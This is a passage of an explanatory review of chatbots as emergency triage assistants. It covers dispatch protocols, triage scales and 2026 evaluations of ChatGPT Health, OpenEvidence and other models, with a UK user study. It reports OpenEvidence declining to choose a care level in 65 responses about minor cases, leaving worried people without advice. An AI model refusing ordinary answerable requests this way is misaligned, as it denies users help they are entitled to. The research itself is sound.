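# Chatbots as Emergency Responders and Triage Assistants: Safety and Pre-Deployment Evaluation

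## What jobs are chatbots being given in emergencies?

Chatbots and voice agents built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies) now do some of the work once done by nurses, ambulance call-takers and first-aid instructors. Some respond to people who type in their symptoms and ask whether to call an ambulance. Others answer non-emergency police and ambulance lines, transcribe or translate emergency calls while a human handles them, or guide bystanders through first aid. Most of this work involves triage, which means sorting people by how urgently they need help. Triage ends in a disposition, which is a recommended course of action such as caring for yourself at home, seeing a doctor within 48 hours or calling an ambulance.

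Emergency services have triaged people by telephone for decades, and their procedure is the obvious yardstick for the software.

### How a human handles the call

A 911 call-taker answers the call, questions the caller and gives instructions, and in some centres also sends the crew. The Alabama 9-1-1 Board's *Alabama Emergency Medical Dispatch Guidebook* (2023) sets the order of the questions. The call-taker first asks for the address, then for the number the caller is phoning from, so that the centre can find the patient or ring back if the line drops. The call-taker then asks what the emergency is, followed by questions about safe access to the scene, the caller's name, and the patient's age and sex.

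The call-taker then asks whether the patient is conscious and able to talk, and whether the patient is breathing normally. If both answers are no, the call-taker stops asking questions and turns to instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which have separate pages for adults, children and infants. If the patient is unconscious and the caller cannot tell whether the breathing is normal, the call-taker turns to the card for cardiac arrest, the sudden stopping of the heart. If the patient is conscious and breathing normally, the call-taker uses the card for the main complaint, which can be anything from abdominal pain to a vehicle in water.

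For an allergic reaction to a sting, the call-taker follows the card and asks about earlier reactions, difficulty swallowing or breathing, hives and swelling, and whether the symptoms are getting worse. Trouble breathing or a swollen throat calls for an advanced life support crew, while hives in one area call for a basic one. The call-taker also gives the caller pre-arrival instructions, which are first-aid directions to follow until a crew arrives. These are to use the patient's adrenaline injector if there is one, scrape the stinger away with a dull edge, give the patient nothing to eat or drink, and call back if anything changes.

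Many centres turn callers' answers into a priority code. In *The Principles of Emergency Medical Dispatch*, Clawson and Dernocoeur set out six levels, from Echo, the most urgent, through Delta, Charlie, Bravo and Alpha to Omega, and let each ambulance service decide what to send for each level. In Greenville County, South Carolina, an unconscious assault victim is coded 4-D-2, meaning card 4, Delta level, second finding on the list. A victim who is awake but not alert is coded 4-D-3, which is also Delta level, but the county sends only its Charlie-level response.

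*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a standard emergency call into six phases: intake, scene assessment, dispatch, updates, pre-arrival instructions and closure. The ambulance is therefore already on its way when the call-taker coaches the caller. In many North American centres, a separate radio dispatcher directs the vehicles. In mainland China, hospital-based centres answer the 120 line, and their ambulances commonly carry a doctor and a nurse. In the Copenhagen region, nurses and paramedics question the caller, and logistics staff send the vehicle (*Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*).

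Emergency call services differ much more in their staffing than in the questions they ask. The *Emergency Medical Dispatch Protocol Reference System* from South Africa's Western Cape Department of Health opens with the same three questions as Alabama's, in the same order, and soon covers consciousness and breathing. Copenhagen's call-takers first ask what the problem is and whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, then work through a flowchart with 38 main categories, according to *Why and when citizens call for emergency help*.

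### Why call-takers follow a script

Callers are poor at reporting what matters, through no fault of their own. Patterson, writing in the journal of the organisation behind one widely used script, explains that they may diagnose themselves, not know which details are clinically important, have several problems at once, or be distressed. The script therefore asks callers to "tell me exactly what happened", so that they give the call-taker a description to interpret instead of their own diagnosis.

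The fixed order also protects against the call-taker's natural urge to pursue the most interesting complaint first. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review of how call-takers recognise cardiac arrest, includes a study in which those who followed up the caller's complaint before checking consciousness and breathing were slower to recognise the arrest and to start CPR instructions. The review found that poor adherence to the script was one of the main reasons for missing an arrest, and several of its studies traced misses to call-takers who never asked about breathing. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* explains that in the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System, one of the two triage systems that English ambulance services use, two negative answers on consciousness and breathing are enough for the highest level of response. Fraizer, in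 *Completely Alert?*, describes how later questions refine that first check, moving from whether the patient is conscious and breathing at all to how alert the patient is and how normal the breathing is.

Dispatch scripts are imperfect, so a chatbot that matched the human procedure exactly would still miss some emergencies. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scripted dispatch had limited sensitivity for cardiac arrest and only modest success in predicting which patients needed advanced life support.

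### Triage scales and triage errors

A triage scale is a ranked set of urgency levels, each tied to a response. England's ambulance services use four levels. The response times below come from *Response time targets* by SECAmb, the ambulance service for England's south-east coast, and the examples come from the London Ambulance Service's *Ambulance response categories*.

| Category | Example | National standard |
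|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | Cardiac arrest | 7 minutes on average, 90% within 15 minutes |
| 2, emergency | Stroke | 18 minutes on average (currently relaxed to 30), 90% within 40 minutes |
| 3, urgent | Abdominal pain | 90% within 2 hours |
| 4, less urgent | Back pain, diarrhoea and vomiting | 90% within 3 hours; some callers get telephone advice or a referral instead |

ENA's *Emergency Severity Index (ESI)* sets out a five-level scale for emergency departments, based on how ill patients are and what resources they will need. A chatbot's advice has to fit a scale like this before anyone can mark it right or wrong.

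Under-triage means assigning a less urgent disposition than the case needs. For example, putting a stroke in Category 3 could lengthen the wait under the English standards from 18 or 30 minutes to two hours. Over-triage means assigning a more urgent disposition than the case needs, such as an ambulance for a pulled muscle. It wastes the patient's time and perhaps money, and it can tie up a crew that someone else needs.

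Two further measures, sensitivity and specificity, apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone needs an ambulance. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 50 of them need an ambulance. The chatbot advises 45 of the 50 to call one. Its sensitivity, the share of true emergencies it identifies, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The other five are cases of under-triage. The chatbot also advises 190 of the 950 people who do not need an ambulance to call one, and these are cases of over-triage. Its specificity, the share of non-emergencies it correctly identifies, is 760 out of 950, or 80%.

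Both pairs of terms depend on choices the evaluator makes. The five misses are 10% of the emergencies but only 0.5% of the conversations, so an under-triage rate means little without its denominator. Sensitivity depends on where the evaluator sets the cutoff on the triage scale. If sending an ambulance is all that matters, the stroke in Category 3 can count as a success.

### Four roles for AI

The same wrong answer can be harmless in one setting and fatal in another, depending on who acts on it and whether anyone can notice the mistake. Current uses fall into four roles based on these two factors, and the roles also differ in legal status.

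| Role | Who acts on the output | Who can catch an error | Time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot asked about symptoms | The user | The user, or anyone the user consults | Minutes to days, depending on the illness |
| Voice agent on a non-emergency line | The agent, by transferring or closing the call; then the caller | The caller, or staff monitoring the line | Usually the length of the call |
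| Tool advising a human call-taker | The call-taker | The call-taker, who is also listening to the caller | Seconds, during the call |
| Coach giving first-aid steps | The patient or a bystander | A call-taker, if one is on the line | Almost none |

Public chatbots are by far the most familiar of these. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% of whom use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a triage question. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, got similar results that spring, when 32% had used AI for health advice in the past year and 16% of adults had used it to help decide whether to seek care. In an earlier survey, from the last months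 of 2025, West Health (2026) and Gallup put total use at one adult in four. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* reports OpenAI's own count of more than 40 million people asking ChatGPT health questions every day.

Most people still look elsewhere first for health information. YouGov found that 8% of Americans turn to AI first, compared with 24% for search engines and 22% for health professionals. The survey by Kikuchi and colleagues didn't include emergencies among the eight purposes it covered, so it doesn't show how many people consult a chatbot about something that needs an ambulance. But a service that people use to find out what their symptoms mean can't avoid receiving some emergencies.

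KFF's AI health users turned to chatbots mainly for speed, with 65% saying that wanting quick or immediate advice was a major reason. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for about a third of users with household incomes below $40,000. For people who struggle to get or afford care, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all, which is probably the best argument for public chatbots.

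A person who asks a chatbot because they cannot judge their own symptoms is badly placed to judge the reply. A doctor may catch the error later, and 58% of KFF's respondents who used AI for physical health did follow up with a professional. In Gallup's research, however, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit. Over-triage tends to get corrected because the user sees a clinician who can send them home, but under-triage may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

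Several US emergency call centres use voice agents to answer their non-emergency lines. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that many centres are short-staffed and carry a heavy load of non-emergency calls. The same staff often answer both kinds of line. The US call-processing standard, reproduced in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, requires centres to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and to take them ahead of non-emergency calls, so non-emergency callers wait when centres are busy. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted in March 2025 that voice assistants can handle much of this non-emergency load and leave staff free for emergencies.

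Callers choose the line themselves, before anyone has triaged them, so an emergency can reach the non-emergency line. Somebody whose father is having a stroke may well ring that number because he "just seems a bit confused". The agent then has to recognise the emergency and pass the call to a human, a step known as escalation. If it doesn't, the call may end with a reference number, and staff may not learn of the emergency until afterwards.

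In the third role, a human stays in charge. CISA describes software that transcribes a call as it happens, flags words associated with emergencies, and translates for callers who do not speak English. *Supporting Callers' Needs in Crisis* (Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 253 people in the United States who had called 911 about a medical emergency. Of these, 81 had trouble describing where they were, 78 had trouble explaining what was wrong, and 45 met a language barrier. The survey probably understates how common language barriers are, because the sample came from online survey panels and 222 respondents rated their English as very fluent. CISA says live translation lets call-takers process calls 70% faster by removing the third-party interpreter, but it does not explain in its overview what comparison produced that figure.

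Call-takers can catch some transcription errors by listening to the caller. If they hear gasping, for example, they can ignore a transcript that doesn't mention breathing trouble. Translation errors are harder to catch, because a call-taker who speaks no Vietnamese wouldn't know if the software turned "he can't breathe" into "he is tired". Participants in Zhang and colleagues' design workshops worried about mistranslation, particularly of medical terms and dialects, and proposed showing the text in both languages so that somebody could check it. They also liked the idea of AI sorting calls by urgency during large incidents, as long as call-takers kept oversight.

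First-aid coaching leaves the least room for error, because the listener acts at once and usually has no training. A small mistake about the situation can lead to the opposite of the right advice. Under the Alabama guidebook, callers should put a heat burn in cool water, but brush a powdered chemical off the skin and keep water away from it. The guidebook also rules out teaching tourniquet use by phone, because nobody can teach it properly that way.

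A human coach can hear feedback, such as the caller's counting or a change in the patient's breathing, and correct what is going wrong. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted video on 911 calls so that the call-taker could watch the CPR and guide it. A text-based chatbot receives only what the bystander types, and a bystander can't type while using both hands for chest compressions.

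## Do chatbots recognise an emergency when all the facts are given?

The easiest test of a triage chatbot gives it all the facts, so it doesn't have to ask questions. The tester pastes in a vignette, a short written case with an agreed correct answer, and the chatbot chooses a disposition. In these tests, chatbots almost always recognise a classic emergency such as a stroke. They are less reliable when a patient is getting worse but is not yet in obvious danger, and researchers have disagreed for much of 2026 about how much less reliable they are.

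The disagreement began with a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began the three-day test two days after the launch. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine* that February, reported that the product recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies.

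### How the test worked

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios across 21 areas of medicine, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body runs short of insulin. Each scenario had two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs, blood results and examination findings.

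Three physicians then placed each vignette on a four-level scale: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. They settled on a single right answer for half the vignettes, the clear cases, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, the edge cases. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But other doctors might agree less, because all three worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, as Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers.

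ChatGPT Health received each vignette 16 times, always in a new conversation and with small changes to the patient's circumstances. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. In half the messages a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in half the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. The 60 vignettes produced 960 responses in total.

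The prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence as a percentage. The chatbot had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a clarifying question.

The results for the clear cases were good in the middle of the scale and poor at both ends.

| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
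|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 128 | 35% | not possible | 65% |
| B, doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C, doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D, emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | not possible |

### Where the 52% comes from

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 concern two patients, one with asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis. In all 33, ChatGPT Health chose C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for all of these patients.

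| Scenario | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Pooling all six scenarios would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, and a different choice of scenarios could have produced almost any other figure. The team ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The same reviewer objected that the figure of 960 responses overstated how much was tested, because most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers. Sixteen nearly identical messages about one asthma patient show little about other patients, so the number of separate cases matters far more than the number of responses.

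The asthma case is nevertheless worrying. The patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler had only partly helped. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood oxygen was 93–94%, and their peak flow, which measures how fast a person can blow air out, was 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. Carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, this combination means breathing may soon fail. One reply described the carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well". It added that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and still advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Other replies treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, but a patient who waits to lose that ability before seeking help has waited too long.

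The ketoacidosis replies had a similar flaw. Several correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but still chose C, although even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment. All five misses came from the version with blood results, and some of those replies described the patient's normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. Five responses about one patient are too few to show that the extra facts made the advice worse. Across both emergencies, the under-triage rate was 56% with measurements and 47% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

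The chatbot's stated confidence would not have helped users spot its wrong answers. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty.

### Over-triage and the reassuring friend

ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 83 of the 128 responses about patients who could safely have stayed at home. The over-triage rate was 34% when the message included measurements and 95% when it gave only symptoms and history. Few people at home have recent blood results, so the higher rate is probably closer to what an ordinary user with a minor complaint would get. Some of these errors were mild. In 31 of 32 responses, the chatbot sent a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding to a doctor. The physicians' answer was to watch it at home, but many doctors would find the chatbot's caution acceptable.

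The remark from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms had an effect only in the edge cases. There, the chatbot departed from its usual answer in 8 of 240 responses (3%) without the remark and 32 of 240 (13%) with it. Of the 40 departures in total, only 21 were toward less urgent care, and only 3 of all 480 edge-case responses were less urgent than the physicians would accept. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that could be due to chance.

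Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule one out. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those for white patients.

### The objection that nobody uses a chatbot this way

OpenAI welcomed independent research but rejected the method. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports a company spokesperson as saying that the product was built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions and add context, not for giving a single recommendation from a single message. OpenAI also said that only a limited number of people had access at the time. Pulse Today reported that the company also said it continually updates the model.

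One of the journal's reviewers had already asked the team to let the chatbot answer in its own words. The team had tested only one wording of the prompt and did not add another. They acknowledged this limitation but argued that the chatbot was unlikely to perform better in real use, because real users would give less complete and less orderly information than the vignettes contained.

That argument is only partly convincing. Real users do leave things out, but in a real conversation a chatbot can ask about what is missing, and the prompt did not allow that. Requiring a single letter as the answer is a separate problem. "Go today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is reasonable advice, but it doesn't match any one of the four letters. An experiment can test whether these restrictions made the chatbot look worse than it was.

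### Changing the format and keeping the patient

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report two such experiments in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they ran the experiments, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The first study used 17 new scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right level 63.6% of the time under the restrictive prompt and 70.1% of the time when they received ordinary patient-style messages and could answer freely. The team ran one asthma case 25 times in each format, changing only how the model had to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could use its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25, and Gemini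 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

An earlier version of the paper, based on this study alone, attributed the errors to the format rather than the models' ability. But the study's ketoacidosis patient was far sicker than the original one, with three days of missed insulin, vomiting and rapid breathing, so it was no surprise that every model got that case right. The patient-style condition also changed several things at once, including the models' background instructions.

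For the second study, the team ran the basic version of the original 60 vignettes, without the friend's remark or any obstacle to care, through six models in four formats. A physician who had not seen the models' answers checked whether the patient-style rewrites kept the same facts and urgency, and the team replaced eight that did not. The last column of the table covers only the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that the 52% figure is based on.

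| Message | Form of answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, word for word | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text did slightly worse than the original prompt. The best results came from patient-style messages that required the chatbot to answer with a letter, almost the reverse of what the first study had suggested. So the team withdrew its general claim that natural conversation improves triage.

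In the emergencies, the form of the answer made a large difference. When the ketoacidosis patient described only symptoms and the models had to answer with a letter, all 12 responses chose the emergency department. When the models answered the same message in their own words, one AI judge counted only 3 of 12 responses as emergency advice, and the other counted 6. These prose answers typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get medical care today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. Every free-text miss was same-day advice, which counted as C because the four-level scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours".

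A patient who follows the ketoacidosis advice will probably reach the emergency department that day, so I would not read 50% as the rate at which these models leave people in danger. But the advice leaves the patient with another decision to make, and someone who is tired and nauseous might not follow through. About 60% of all free-text answers made emergency care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient, who could not reply in either experiment.

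The wording around a case can also help one model and hurt another. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to reason like an experienced frontline clinician, and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon it needed attention, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest figure in either study. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.7% with the same instruction and cases. These were single runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a company that tests a model under one set of instructions and releases it under another can't assume the results carry over.

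### Who marks the answers?

Answers given as a letter can be scored automatically, but free-text answers need a judge to decide what they recommend. In the second study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the judges, and they disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style free-text answers. The team then chose 24 answers, deliberately including many difficult ones, and had a physician label them without seeing the AI judges' labels. The physician gave a usable label to 23 of them, matching both judges on only 4 and at least one judge on 14.

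A second look at 15 disputed answers explained much of this. When the physician considered only what the answer literally recommended, at least one of the two judges agreed every time, although that is a fairly low bar. When the physician decided what the patient should do, the choice fell within the original study's accepted range in only 6 of the 15 cases. So the judges had mostly understood the answers, and the bigger disagreement was between doctors about the right level of care. The physician rated 20 of the 23 answers as safe, but one doctor's view of a small and deliberately awkward sample is weak evidence of how safe the models are in general.

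AI judges look weaker when they have to rate quality. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to score two triage tools on matters such as clarity and whether they had asked enough questions. Its scores correlated with clinicians' scores at only about 0.19 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Giving it a clinician's reference answer raised the correlation on whether the triage advice was appropriate, the question that matters most here, from 0.31 to 0.73 for one of the tools.

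### What survives of the original finding

The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It depends too heavily on one asthma patient, and other models given the identical prompt scored much better. The figure is unstable even for ChatGPT Health, whose published answers to the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes contain one miss in four.

The symptoms-only asthma case is also poor evidence. The original team justified the emergency label with the patient's carbon dioxide, peak flow and blood oxygen measurements. The symptoms-only version left those measurements out but kept the same correct answer. Most of the models chose C for it in every format, and the physician in the audit did not think the patient clearly needed the emergency department.

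The asthma case with measurements is much stronger evidence against ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting in 13 of 16 responses, while the six models in the second study chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the same prompt, so the prompt's format can't explain the difference. The auditing physician disputed the correct answer for this version too, but three physicians and the published guidelines supported it. I find their case more persuasive here because the blood results already show that the patient is struggling to breathe.

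The effect of a reassuring friend also persists, and for some models it may be worse than the first study suggested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case. It recommended emergency care in 8 of 8 responses without the friend's remark and in 1 of 8 with it. The case was a clear emergency, where ChatGPT Health had shown no such effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 variants.

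### Other products and newer models on the same cases

OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches medical literature before answering, also over-triaged minor complaints. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave it the same 960 prompts. It over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases, close to ChatGPT Health's 65%, but under-triaged only 12.5% of the emergencies. All of those misses came from the symptoms-only versions, where the under-triage rate was 25%. The friend's remark made no difference to its triage.

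OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 responses, always for a symptoms-only case that needed home care or a routine appointment. Refusing is safer than guessing wrong when the patient is seriously ill, but it leaves a worried person with no advice. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. The test used the same vignettes and correct answers as that study, so it shares the weakness of including only two emergency conditions.

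Newer general-purpose models catch nearly all of these emergencies when asked a simpler question. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 whether each patient should go to the emergency department immediately, yes or no. Excluding cases where the physicians were unsure between C and D, the models caught 94–100% of emergencies and sent 12–28% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies, with about 10% false alarms. Part of the improvement may come from the yes-or-no format, which removes a middle option that models might otherwise choose, seeing a doctor the next day.

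Yamin and colleagues also tried to find out why ChatGPT Health had done so badly. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and in a separate conversation for its decision. If missing an emergency costs C<sub>miss</sub> and an unnecessary visit costs C<sub>visit</sub>, the choice with the lowest expected cost is to send the patient whenever the probability is above

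C<sub>visit</sub> / (C<sub>visit</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>).

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a chatbot should advise a visit when the probability of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A model can therefore estimate the danger accurately and still give poor advice because it recommends a visit only when an emergency is nearly certain.

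The threshold for calling a case an emergency seems to be a large part of what went wrong. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, and found that its probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. The threshold isn't the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers couldn't examine the original version of ChatGPT Health because OpenAI had not published its instructions and it was no longer accessible.

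### Asking the same question again

A chatbot can give different answers to identical messages, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* measured this by running 45 vignettes ten times on each of 16 ChatGPT models, which produced 7,200 answers. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although the reasoning models improved at recognising self-care cases. The models tested included o1-mini and o4-mini, which are now old, so the lack of progress is weak evidence about current models.

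The study also tested ways of combining repeated answers. Choosing the least urgent answer raised accuracy by four percentage points, presumably because most of the models' errors were over-triage. But this rule can make a tool more dangerous for the few people who are seriously ill, even as it improves average accuracy. If nine answers advise calling an ambulance and one advises staying at home, the rule selects staying at home.

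A consistent tool can still be unsafe. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 vignettes 20 times each through two tools. The first relied entirely on GPT-5.2, and on average 85% of its runs agreed on the most common urgency level. Its advice to the patient was more consistent, at 95%. The second tool used a fixed statistical formula to set the urgency level and never varied, but in a larger test it under-triaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1% for the first.

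### Tests with real patients' records

That larger test used 10,030 emergency department visits from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. GPT-5.2 matched the triage nurse's level on the five-level Emergency Severity Index in 57.5% of cases. It rated 67.1% of the patients whom nurses had placed at level 1, the most urgent, as less urgent, but it placed nearly all of them at level 2, which still calls for emergency care. This error would matter much more to a hospital deciding whom to treat first than to someone at home deciding whether to go.

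The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the nurses had vital signs and could see the patient. Every patient in the set was eventually admitted to hospital, and only 43 were at the two least urgent levels, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.2 would recognise people who could safely stay at home. The model was weak on sudden neurological problems, under-triaging 26.3% of them.

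Heerschap and colleagues also tested 12 cases of stroke, heart attack and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). In 3 of the 12, GPT-5.2's most frequent answer was less urgent than the case required. ChatGPT Health's perfect score on textbook emergencies may therefore be partly due to how clear textbook cases are.

Nurses also make triage mistakes, which limits what can be concluded from these scores. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits that classed 32.2% of triage decisions as wrong, including 3.3% as under-triage. If the nurses' levels in MIMIC-IV are wrong at a similar rate, even a perfect model would often disagree with them. Zhu and colleagues also turned 4,041 real visits into simulated triage conversations and gave several models the finished transcripts. Claude Fable 5 came closest to the recorded urgency levels, ahead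 of GPT-5.6.

The best results with real patients come from a model trained only to decide whether chest pain came from acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and the unstable angina that can precede them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the model, TriageMaster-70B, for *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*. It received only the patient's account, medical history and vital signs, without a heart tracing or blood test. On the records of 16,428 patients, it caught 95.3% of true cases, while a panel of 20 cardiologists caught 91.0%.

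The team then used the model in four Chinese hospitals as 512 patients arrived. It identified 96.7% of the 164 cases and correctly ruled out the condition in 92.3% of the other patients. These figures are impressive for a decision that doctors often have to make before any test results arrive. But the same four hospitals had supplied the training data, and nearly a third of the patients had the condition, a far higher proportion than among people with chest pain in the community. Emergency doctors also typed in the patients' accounts, so the model never had to obtain them from frightened patients itself.

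## What changes when a real person has to describe the emergency?

People who describe their own symptoms to a chatbot have to choose which facts to mention, usually without knowing which ones matter, and then make sense of the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three chatbots did well when they received the full written case. Participants who consulted the same chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than those who looked things up for themselves.

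### How the Oxford experiment worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised each one until they agreed on a single best disposition. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario and marked the dangerous ones as red flags.

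Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. In one, the patient is a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. They then chose between self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice.

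The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could send as many messages as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group supplied 600 answers. For comparison, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

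| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

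On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of chatbot users named one, then a little under half of the controls did. Controls were also more likely to name a red-flag condition.

The four groups did not differ significantly on disposition, which matters more in an emergency than the name of the illness. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models' advantage over their users was much smaller for disposition than for naming conditions, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

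In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The disposition results support only the narrower conclusion that these chatbots were about as unreliable as the alternatives people already use. The study can't show whether a chatbot is better than no advice, because the control group could look for help elsewhere.

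Users' opinions would not have revealed the problem. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the controls to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they were no better at choosing the right level of care and were worse at identifying relevant medical conditions.

### Where the information was lost

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, well below their scores when given the full text. Some of this drop may come from the difference in tasks, since the researchers asked the models directly for conditions, while participants could ask whatever they wanted. But many participants also left out facts the model needed.

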